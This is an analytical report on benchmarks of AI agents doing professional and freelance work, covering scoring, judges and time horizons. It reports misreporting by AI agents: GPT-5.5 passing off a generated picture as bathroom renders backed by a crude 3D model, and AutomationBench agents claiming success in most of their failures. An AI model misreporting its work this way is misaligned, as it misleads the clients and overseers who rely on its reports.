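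The last metric, Elo, measures progress even among deliverables that a client would reject. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables and choose the one closer to what a client would accept, so a poor deliverable still beats an empty folder. If both are acceptable, they choose the higher-quality one. The researchers combine these results with the comparisons against humans and set the human baseline at 1,000 points. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Manus scored 509, which implies odds of about 17 to 1 against it in a comparison with a professional. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, even though all of them failed almost every project.

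### How reliable the verdicts are

The Remote Labor Index paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI deliverable passed. Because nearly everything failed, chance alone could produce this much agreement, as with the weakest models on GDPval. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of the deliverables would agree just as often. At Fable 5's success rate, random agreement would be about 73%, so a high agreement rate on its work would be better evidence that evaluators judge consistently.

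The headline agreement rate cannot show that evaluators recognize the same differences in quality, but the Elo comparisons suggest they do. Evaluators choosing between two AI deliverables, with a tie as the third option, agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

In the first study, the researchers also checked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, which should have caught most undeserved successes. They checked the failures less thoroughly. Two researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found none in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work, which puts the error rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But even a 5% error rate would mean 12 wrongly rejected deliverables among 240 projects, twice the six that Manus got accepted. The early scores were certainly low, but the true scores could be two or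 three times as high.

### Scores from October 2025 to mid-2026

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. The intervals in this table, calculated by Wilson's method, show roughly how much each score could have varied if the researchers had drawn a different 240 projects of the same kind.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 | Approximate 95% interval |
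|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |

The increase from six projects to 38 is far too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In the first study, the agents between first and last place completed between three and five projects each, so their order meant very little. The increase also took longer than the time between the publication dates, because Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025.

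The leaderboard scores appear to include the ten projects that the researchers published, although Scale Labs states that the leaderboard uses only the 230 private ones. A score of 2.50% is exactly 6 out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 produces it. If so, a model that had trained on the public projects could gain up to four percentage points.

Fable 5's score was the highest on Scale Labs' leaderboard in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had reported it as 16.1%, slightly above the current figure. In November, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, which takes its results from the public leaderboards, still described scores as in the low single digits, which was out of date. Developers have released stronger models since Fable 5, and they may well do better on RLI, but a higher score wouldn't make them interchangeable with staff.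 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### How the first agents failed

The researchers sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
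|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of these failures were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others made childlike drawings out of basic shapes, used robotic voice-overs, or produced views of a house that looked different in each one. The evaluation instructions also included warnings about subtler faults, such as delivering an ordinary image when the client needs vector graphics, which a designer can enlarge without blurring.

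The agents did best when the work consisted mainly of sound, text, code or a single image. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, wrote reports and built interactive charts. Manus completed a pair of Halloween advertisements that had to combine a client's recipe photos with a discount code.

The researchers trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work. An agent that writes the code for a web game without playing it cannot tell whether the objects bounce properly. An agent that edits a 3D model without looking at it from several angles may miss a misplaced wall. GPT-5 left black squares in its PDFs on GDPval, a simpler case of the same problem.

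### Better models and better conditions

The 2026 agents also ran under much better conditions than the 2025 agents, so better models explain only part of the sixfold increase.

In the first study, some models worked only by typing commands at a command line. Others could also use the mouse and keyboard in a graphical desktop, in sessions that lasted an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety now runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, and also lets them operate graphical programs. The agents have a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video. They get up to 24 hours for each project and a powerful graphics processor when they need one.

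The biggest change may be a second agent that acts as a critic. The Center found that agents overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic finds no more problems or the budget runs out. This addresses a problem the researchers had identified in 2025, which was that agents failed to check their work.

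The maximum budget also rose, from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per unit of text. The higher limit would probably have made little difference by itself. In the first study, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never reached the $30 limit. They stopped because they judged the work to be finished. A critic that sends work back can lead them to spend more.

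Early evidence showed that the set-up can affect results, although the numbers were tiny. GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line and two with the graphical desktop, apparently because it was not yet good at using the desktop. A score for an older model in the new set-up would show how much of the increase comes from better conditions, but the leaderboard doesn't have one.

The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 completed 38 projects to Opus 4.8's 20, a difference that would rarely arise by chance between equally good models. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, but much of the extra money went on its higher prices. So most of the near-doubling probably came from a better model. It is impossible to tell how much of the earlier increase, from six projects to 20, came from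 better models.

If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 allowed under the new conditions on every project, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 successes. That is more than the average price of hiring the freelancer, and it excludes the cost of paying someone to check which deliverables are good. The actual cost was lower, because the Center chose a limit that agents would not reach on too many projects. But an agent that succeeds on about one project in six must cost much less per attempt than a freelancer to save a client money.

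### The automated judge and the faked bathroom

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judge from a frontier AI agent, which opens the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center then adjusted the judge's passing threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. That rate represents only about 32 accepted deliverables out of 960, so the judge had few examples of success.

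The judge overrated models it had not seen before. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, 2.9 times the 6.25% that human evaluators had passed. For Opus 4.8 it passed 18.8%, 2.3 times the human figure of 8.33%. Human evaluators had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge passed.

It was much better at ranking the models. Its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means an identical order, and it placed both new models well above the older ones. The Center concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring how much work AI can do.

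One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how a judge can make a mistake. A client wanted an accurate floor plan of an apartment, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Such images normally come from a 3D model of the room, so that they match the floor plan. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block with no surface textures.

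An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes in it. The Center argues that current agents are weakest at this kind of work, so an AI judge tends to miss the same things as the AI it is judging. GPT-5.5 worked under the new set-up, so the critic agent apparently failed to catch the picture too. The client would have found out as soon as a builder tried to take a measurement from the model.

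This result also affects how much weight to give GDPval-AA, where AI judges do all the grading. Its tasks mostly involve simpler files, and its judges only compare models with one another, which is what RLI's judge did best. But RLI's judge exaggerated the new models' lead over the old ones, so the order of models on GDPval-AA may be more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

### Why scores are so much higher on GDPval

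In late 2025, the best model on GDPval won or tied almost half of its comparisons with professionals, while the best agent on RLI completed one project in 40. The benchmarks came out within about a month of each other and tested several of the same models, so the gap must come from differences between the tests.

Vague instructions can explain only part of the large gap between AI's results on GDPval and RLI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval's detailed task descriptions make the work easier for AI, whereas RLI uses the underspecified briefs of real freelance work. GPT-5 did do worse on GDPval when the researchers cut details from the requests. But RLI's creators removed projects whose briefs were incomplete, and some of the remaining briefs are very precise. The one for the apartment, for example, specifies which drawings need measurements in feet and inches.

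RLI's acceptance standard also explains less of the gap between RLI and GDPval scores than its wording suggests. GDPval counts a win or tie, while RLI requires work that is as good as the professional's and that a client would accept. The second condition adds little, because the researchers chose only projects where the professional's work was acceptable, and anything as good as that work should be acceptable too. Majority voting makes a modest difference. If an AI had a 39% chance of a win or tie with each of three independent graders, it would get a win or tie from a majority of them only 34% of the time. RLI's evaluators also know which work is human, which could lower scores further, but nobody has measured by how much.

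RLI also requires complete projects, and one missing part can ruin an otherwise good delivery. For the apartment, the client wanted three bathroom designs with at least three views each, six furniture layouts, and separate plans for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and the toilet. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten parts right would get all ten right only 35% of the time. This probably contributes to the gap. But if it were the main cause, longer projects would probably fail more often, and the Center for AI Safety found that success rates do not fall with length.

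The most important difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of the reading, analysis and writing that language models do best. RLI leaves out most writing and concentrates on video, animation, architecture, product design and 3D modelling, where an agent has to operate specialized software and judge the result by eye or ear. Results within RLI support this explanation, because the first agents did well on reports, charts and single images and badly on animations and floor plans. A law firm would therefore learn more about what AI can do for it from GDPval, and an animation studio from RLI.

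## Whether longer work is harder for AI: worker surveys and freelance data

A time horizon is a useful summary only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is true of METR's software tasks, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was only about ten percentage points less likely to do acceptable work on a written assignment that takes a person 40 hours than on one that takes an hour. AI agents also did no worse on long freelance projects than on short ones in the Remote Labor Index.

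Mertens and his colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group named their paper after two ways that AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing at almost every task of a certain length to completing almost all of them. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. The steeper the success-duration curve, the more progress resembles a crashing wave.

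### How workers rated the answers

The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the database that GDPval also used. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 where a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned each of these tasks into realistic scenarios of about 150 words and rejected any that lacked necessary information or needed something other than a written answer.

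In one five-minute scenario, a restaurant's till has failed, and a waiter has to write three checks by hand for a table of five, accounting for different taxes on food and alcohol, half-price appetizers and a gift card. In a week-long scenario, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme, with a budget of $150,000, for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

Five AI models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario in up to 700 words. The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker confirmed that a scenario was realistic, rated the five answers from 1 to 9, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers did not tell the workers that AI had written the answers.

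A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient, without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. One answer to the restaurant task failed because it charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 at happy hour.

### A much flatter curve

Workers gave 60% of the answers a 7 or higher. The July 2026 version of the study fits this success-duration curve:

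log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at 50% success and 0.405 at 60%. If a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds fall by 0.27. A drop from 0.405 to 0.135 lowers the success rate from 60% to 53.4%, or by 6.6 percentage points. The curve gives a success rate of 70% for five-minute tasks, 63% for one-hour tasks and 53% for 40-hour tasks.

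The preprint that Mertens and colleagues released in April had found a slightly steeper curve from a much smaller sample.

| | April preprint | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Fitted log-odds | 1.09 − 0.31 × log10(minutes) | 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes) |
| Cost of a tenfold longer task, from 60% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Time for the best models' failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
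| Time for their horizon to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The researchers describe their projections as an upper bound, because they assume that AI will keep improving at its recent pace.

A change in procedure may explain part of the difference in slope. Until early February, every worker saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and the slope in those data is −0.36. After the researchers began randomizing the order, the slope was −0.24. The fixed-order ratings could make up almost three-quarters of the April sample but only a fifth of the July sample.

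Both slopes are far too flat to fit the simple theory that long tasks are hard because an AI runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Under that theory, an AI that completed one-hour tasks 60% of the time would complete ten-hour tasks only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power is about 0.006). Mertens and colleagues suggest a more flexible model, in which the slope depends on how many steps in a task rely on earlier steps. A week of work may have many loosely connected parts, so a weak part doesn't ruin the rest.

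Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, but their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

### The comparison with METR

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR (2026) fits a separate slope for each model, and that slope determines the gap between the two horizons. Since the log-odds are 0 at 50% and 1.386 at 80%, the slope for each tenfold increase in length is:

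−1.386 / log10(289 / 27) = −1.35

This is more than four times as steep as the slope in the April preprint and five times as steep as the one in the July version. Opus 4.5 was one of the best models of its time, so the fairest comparison is with the July slope for the best models of each period, which is −0.31. METR's slope is again more than four times as steep. If an AI succeeds on 60% of tasks of a certain length, METR's slope implies that it will succeed on 28% of tasks ten times as long, while the July curve implies 53%.

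The figure for Opus 4.5 is uncertain. METR (2026) gave its 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours in the original METR study. But earlier models had even steeper curves. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between −1.8 and −2.3.

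Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08. They apparently fitted one curve to all the models together, which would explain why it is flatter than the curves for individual models. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed the slope only to −0.99, so METR's inclusion of very short, easy tasks does not explain the difference between the two studies.

### Why a flat curve makes the horizon fragile

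When the success-duration curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success rates greatly lengthens the 50% time horizon. Doubling that horizon takes a gain of ten percentage points on Opus 4.5's curve, about 2.3 points on the preprint's curve, and about two on the July curve.

The horizon is just as sensitive to the standard of quality. This table uses the July curves for all models together.

| Standard | Answers that meet it | 50% horizon |
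|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | 0.2 seconds |

Nobody does a week-long or split-second job to these standards in any meaningful sense. The last figure lies far outside the data and shows only that these models fall short of the highest standard at every length in the survey. The choice of success rate matters as much. At the lowest standard, these models have a 50% horizon of 100 hours but an 80% horizon of less than three seconds.

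When the study was revised, for example, a modest correction to the success rate multiplied the horizon by about ten. In the April preprint, the best models of the second quarter of 2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours. The July coefficients put it at about 30 hours in the middle of that quarter, but the predicted success rate on a three-hour task rose only from 50% to about 58%.

Doubling times have the same problem. They depend on the slope as well as on how fast the models improve:

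doubling time = log10(2) × steepness / yearly gain in log-odds

In the July data, the best models gained 0.411 in log-odds per year, and the curve had a steepness of 0.308. That gives a doubling time of 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. If the models had improved just as fast but the curve had been as steep as Opus 4.5's, the doubling time would have been about a year.

The 2.7-month figure therefore does not mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at METR's software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months. With a slope of −1.35, doubling every seven months requires log-odds to rise by about 0.7 per year, which is faster than the rise found by the MIT researchers, who recognize this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

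### Whether the flatness is real

Workers guessed how long each task would take, and random errors in their guesses would make the curve look flatter than it is. If some one-hour tasks are recorded as ten-hour tasks and vice versa, the measured success rates at the two lengths move closer together.

The researchers simulated this effect by starting with the slope of −1.08 from METR's data and adding random errors to the workers' estimates until the slope flattened to −0.27. The estimates had to be off by a typical factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

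But the simulation adds errors to estimates that already contain some, so it overstates how wrong the workers would have to be. The usual formula for this kind of error is:

measured slope = true slope × variance of true log durations / variance of reported log durations

For a true slope of −1.08 to look like −0.27, three-quarters of the variance in the reported durations would have to be error. Given the spread of durations that the simulation implies, the reports would typically have to be off by a factor of about 2.3, the square root of 5.5. If they were typically off by a factor of 2, the true slope would be about −0.54, and if they were off by a factor of 1.5, it would be about −0.33.

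Errors of this size are plausible when someone reads 150 words about an invented workplace and guesses how long the job would take. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs. But noise probably does not explain the whole gap. Workers reported average times of about one hour for healthcare support tasks and 21 hours for architecture and engineering, so the estimates reflect at least some real differences. The slope was also the same for workers who passed every attention check as for those who failed one, which suggests that carelessness was not the cause.

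The average curve may also be flat because it mixes occupations whose curves are each steep but drop at different task lengths. The July version tests this by fitting separate curves to 22 job families. This table shows some of them, with 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Job family | Success rate | Slope | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
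| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.06 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |

No family has an interval that reaches −1.08. The curves for individual AI models were not systematically steeper either, so mixing does not explain the gap. Neither healthcare nor law has a significant slope. The interval for healthcare implies that the relationship is absent or weak, but the interval for law, where workers rated only 600 answers, also allows a slope steeper than the average for all jobs.

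Screening could also have flattened the curve. GPT-4 removed tasks where AI would save little time, and GPT-5 rejected scenarios that AI could not complete in writing. If long tasks were more likely to fail these checks, the long tasks left in the survey are unusually easy for AI. Nobody has tested AI on the excluded tasks, many of which were physical.

The answer format probably matters more, because the AI in the survey writes a single short reply whether the job takes a person minutes or weeks. A specialist may need a week to design a leadership programme because she has to interview supervisors, find out what the union will accept and revise the budget. The AI gets the main facts in a paragraph and writes at most 700 words.

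Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have had the opposite effect, because short answers are the biggest handicap on long tasks. That would be true if workers marked answers down for leaving out what a week of work would produce, but they may have accepted a good outline as reasonable. The results for computer and mathematical jobs make this explanation more likely, because these jobs are the closest to METR's tasks, yet their slope is less than a third of the one in METR's data. METR's agents had to write working code, while the survey's models had to write text that looked acceptable to a reader.

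Another scenario asks for a plan to train 25 employees in new software, including how to handle those who resist the change. One of the better answers proposed reminder emails and mandatory individual sessions. The worker rated the plan, but it was never tried on real employees. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should automate today. Murray adds that the information AI had in the study may be incomplete or hard to obtain at a real company.

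### Long and short freelance projects

RLI is a better test in this respect, because agents have to complete whole projects and the recorded times come from the freelancers who did the work. Once AI began to complete more than a handful of projects, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and compared AI's success rates across the groups. The success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as freelancer hours increased.

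The Center therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon for RLI and continues to use the automation rate. It explains that current agents cannot do some tasks that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, but AI may finish them in minutes. The Center adds that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI could change as models improve.

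These data can rule out a steep curve but not a shallow one. Given the spread of project lengths, Claude Fable 5's 38 successes are enough to estimate its slope to within about 0.6 in either direction. A slope like Opus 4.5's on METR's suite would be easy to see, because an agent that completed 25% of three-hour projects would complete only 8% of 30-hour ones. But a slope of −0.27 could easily be mistaken for zero. Manus had only six successes, so its margin is about 1.4, and even a curve as steep as METR's could have gone unnoticed.

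The choice of projects may also have affected the result. If the excluded writing projects were mostly short, the benchmark lost many of the short projects that AI would have completed. The excluded work that requires contact with the client may be longer and harder. Even so, RLI is good evidence that the flat curve is not due only to the MIT survey's short written answers.

### Success rates in real use

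Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, examined tasks that people had given to Anthropic's AI, Claude, and found that it succeeds less often on those that would take a person longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the sample consists of a million conversations on the Claude.ai website and a million records from Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use Claude. All date from November 2025.

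Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours when used through the API and about 19 hours when used on Claude.ai. METR estimated about two hours for the same model.

People on Claude.ai can correct mistakes and break a long job into smaller ones, which probably accounts for much of the difference. They worked on the task with Claude or used it to learn in 52% of Claude.ai conversations, whereas most API use is automated. Anthropic (2026) later found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. The 19-hour figure therefore partly measures the skill of Claude's users. Users also choose what to ask for, and someone who expects Claude to fail at a 20-hour project may never try it.

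Claude estimated both the human time and the success of each task from the transcripts, so it could not check whether a report later misled a client or a program crashed the next day. AI judges can also be too generous, as the automated judge on RLI was.

The gap between 3.5 and 19 hours may also exaggerate the difference between the two settings. On a curve as flat as the MIT survey's, a difference of only five percentage points in success would produce that gap.

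### Horizons in different fields

In January 2026, before the MIT preprint came out, METR published a note on the limits of time horizons, written by one of its original study's main authors. According to the note, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI is bad at interpreting what is on the screen. The author also accepts that the measure doesn't suit every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether AI would succeed. The note's author does not know why, since expensive jobs should generally take longer.

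Even a short time horizon, such as AI may have for computer use, is a good summary of performance if success falls steeply as tasks get longer, but no horizon is a good summary if success barely changes with task length. Mertens and colleagues point out that METR's comparison across fields did not report how steeply success fell.

METR's choice of tasks could make its curves steeper. According to the note, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that AI cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If METR included the long tasks partly because AI fails at them, they will be harder for AI than typical work of the same length.

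The evidence still supports using the time a task takes a human to predict AI success on software tasks with a clear test of whether the result works. Human time predicts success only weakly for written assignments and freelance projects, where a success rate on a particular kind of work is more informative than a time horizon. The size of this difference in predictive strength is uncertain because the MIT researchers never gave their tasks to METR's agents or asked workers to rate the results of METR's tasks.

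Neither approach shows what a very long horizon would mean. According to the METR note, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project if it had the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. The note concludes that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated interaction with a person. The MIT survey can't resolve this either, because the AI only has to design the nine-month leadership programme, not run it.

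## Harder professional benchmarks and trials in live settings

Researchers have tried two ways to make AI tests more like real work than GDPval's one-shot tasks. One is to keep a fixed set of tasks but add vague requests, irrelevant files and misleading records. The other is to give an agent a goal in a live setting, such as getting an app into Apple's App Store, and study closely what it does.

### Fixed tasks with more mess

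Agents' Last Exam consists of projects that professionals had already finished, often after days or weeks of work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields with the help of more than 250 experts, though about 320 tasks still needed a final check when they described the benchmark. The agent works on a remote computer with the software that people in the field use, and has up to five hours.

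A program scores most of the results, which limits what can be a task. The researchers accept a request to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters, but they would reject a request to design a game with monsters, because nobody could check the result objectively. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet before quality counts. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a machine tool would cause a collision, however accurate the finished part would have been.

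The public tasks come in three tiers of difficulty. For two of the strongest agents, the table gives the share of tasks completed in full, followed by the average score with partial credit.

| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% / 64.7% | 34.3% / 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% / 36.0% | 20.9% / 34.1% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% / 11.2% | 0.0% / 5.2% |

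On the hardest tier, the main agents fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average, and the best agents completed only one of the 38. But Sun and colleagues describe the tiers by how well current agents do on them, so a score near zero on the hardest tier is partly a result of how they divided the tasks. GPT-5.5's pass rate of 24% over all three tiers is a better summary. The same agent passes 82% of Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark of command-line work, so these tasks are much harder than Terminal-Bench's.

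The researchers attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that lacked specialist knowledge tended to improvise a script instead of using the specialist's software. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On the easiest tier, Claude Fable 5 and Composer 2.5, a model from the coding company Cursor, both completed 34.3% of the tasks, but Fable 5 cost $953 and Composer 2.5 cost $23.

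*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 tasks from healthcare and finance, which would take a professional an estimated average of about 14 hours in healthcare and 17 in finance. The agent often has to discover that there is a problem before it can solve it. Half of the healthcare requests have fewer than 43 words, whereas the median for GDPval's public tasks is 307. The healthcare requests come with about 20 files on average, many of them irrelevant, and the agent cannot ask for clarification.

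In one task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund, and a colleague asks whether there is any reason to hold them. Somebody has entered a share price of 261 South African cents as 261 rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors and recommended holding the reports. But it missed the hundredfold error and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them.

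In another task, a clinician plans to send a patient home with steroids for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is usually temporary. The chart mentions neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that possibility, then wrote "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and judged the discharge reasonable. This failure of open-world competence would not have shown up if the task had come with a detailed, accurate brief.

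An AI judge checks each deliverable against a list of criteria, typically about 50, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Of the 30 configurations that Finley and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with pass rates of 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median configuration passed 0.6% and 2.5%. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is also an Anthropic model, which could have helped Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 9.6% in healthcare, so favouritism towards the company's models probably doesn't explain much of the lead.

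### Misleading records in simulated business software

Some benchmarks also contain records designed to mislead an agent. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications, including e-mail, calendars and sales databases. The agent has to find the right commands for each application, follow the company's rules and leave correct data behind. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, whose software connects such applications.

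In one task, a product review with outside partners clashes with a strategy session, and the agent has to mark one of them as rescheduled. A spreadsheet of rules gives priority to meetings with a top executive, so the strategy session should stay. But a partner has e-mailed, claiming that the product review is critical and asking for the strategy session to move. The calendars also contain similar meetings at other times, including one already labeled "rescheduled". At the end, a program runs eleven checks, six of them for changes the agent should not have made.

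The partner asks for something the agent should refuse, which is rare in tests of this kind. But the partner doesn't actively work against the agent. It sends one prewritten message and tries nothing else when that fails, whereas a real partner might then phone the executive's assistant.

Finding the right information and rules accounts for most of the difficulty. Even small models scored around 80% to 100% when given hints about which commands to use, but no model reached 10% without them in April 2026. The agents also often claimed success when they had failed, and a real company may have no program to detect these false claims. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91%.

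Scores rose quickly over the following months. eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* reproduces a post in which Wade Foster of Zapier reported 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* has since listed best scores ranging from 43% in human resources to 68% in operations, all from newer models.

Initial scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when current models completed them too easily, so a score below 10% did not mean that AI could do less than a tenth of this kind of office work. The later rise is more informative, but developers can train models for the benchmark. *AssetForge* (2026) describes a way to generate training tasks for business automation agents and uses the 600 public AutomationBench tasks for evaluation. A check found no overlap between the two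 sets of tasks, so gains from such training would not come from memorized answers, though they could still reflect skill at only one kind of task.

### How the scoring rule moves the number

The same work can receive very different scores depending on what counts as success. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Professionals first spent five to ten days acting out invented client projects, and the agents then worked with the files those projects produced. Each task has about four grading criteria, and each agent attempted every task eight times.

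| Scoring rule | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 39.5% | 38.7% | 34.8% |
| All criteria met at least once in eight attempts | 36.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| All criteria met on a single attempt | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| All criteria met on every one of eight attempts | 13.4% | 11.0% | 8.8% |

These models are now old, but their results show how much reliability can vary between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on all eight attempts at 13% of the tasks, on some attempts at another 23%, and on none at about 63%. If it had had the same 24% chance on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 89% of them (1 − 0.76⁸) and on all eight attempts on almost none. GPT-5 showed a similar split on METR's tasks. A banker who can recognize the right answer among eight drafts would benefit from using the model on the mixed group, but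 someone who needs the same job done correctly every week, without checking it, can rely on the model only for the 13%.

Scores also depend on the set-up. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark with each model's default reasoning effort, and cautions that they are not directly comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses maximal effort and newer versions of the simulated applications.

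Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in only 24.7% of its attempts at the healthcare half of DAYJOB. Small slips explain some of this low score, since allowing one missed criterion raises it to 37.8%, but many of the failures were substantial. Opus 5.5 met at least 90% of the criteria in only 62.4% of its attempts, so about half of its failed attempts missed more than a tenth of them. By comparison, an agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 48 criteria would meet all of them in only 23% of its attempts, but at least 90% of them in about 99%.

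A looser threshold can instead pass work with a serious mistake, because DAYJOB gives every criterion equal weight. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error and meet 95% of the criteria, yet still recommend lifting the hold too early, which would send the client the wrong reports.

Strict scoring can also make success depend on a detail. One task in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday errands, is to choose a restaurant that suits a group of friends. The paper reports that 522 of 531 attempts chose the right one, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files it was based on, which the request had asked for. They received the same grade as an answer that chose a restaurant closed for a private party.

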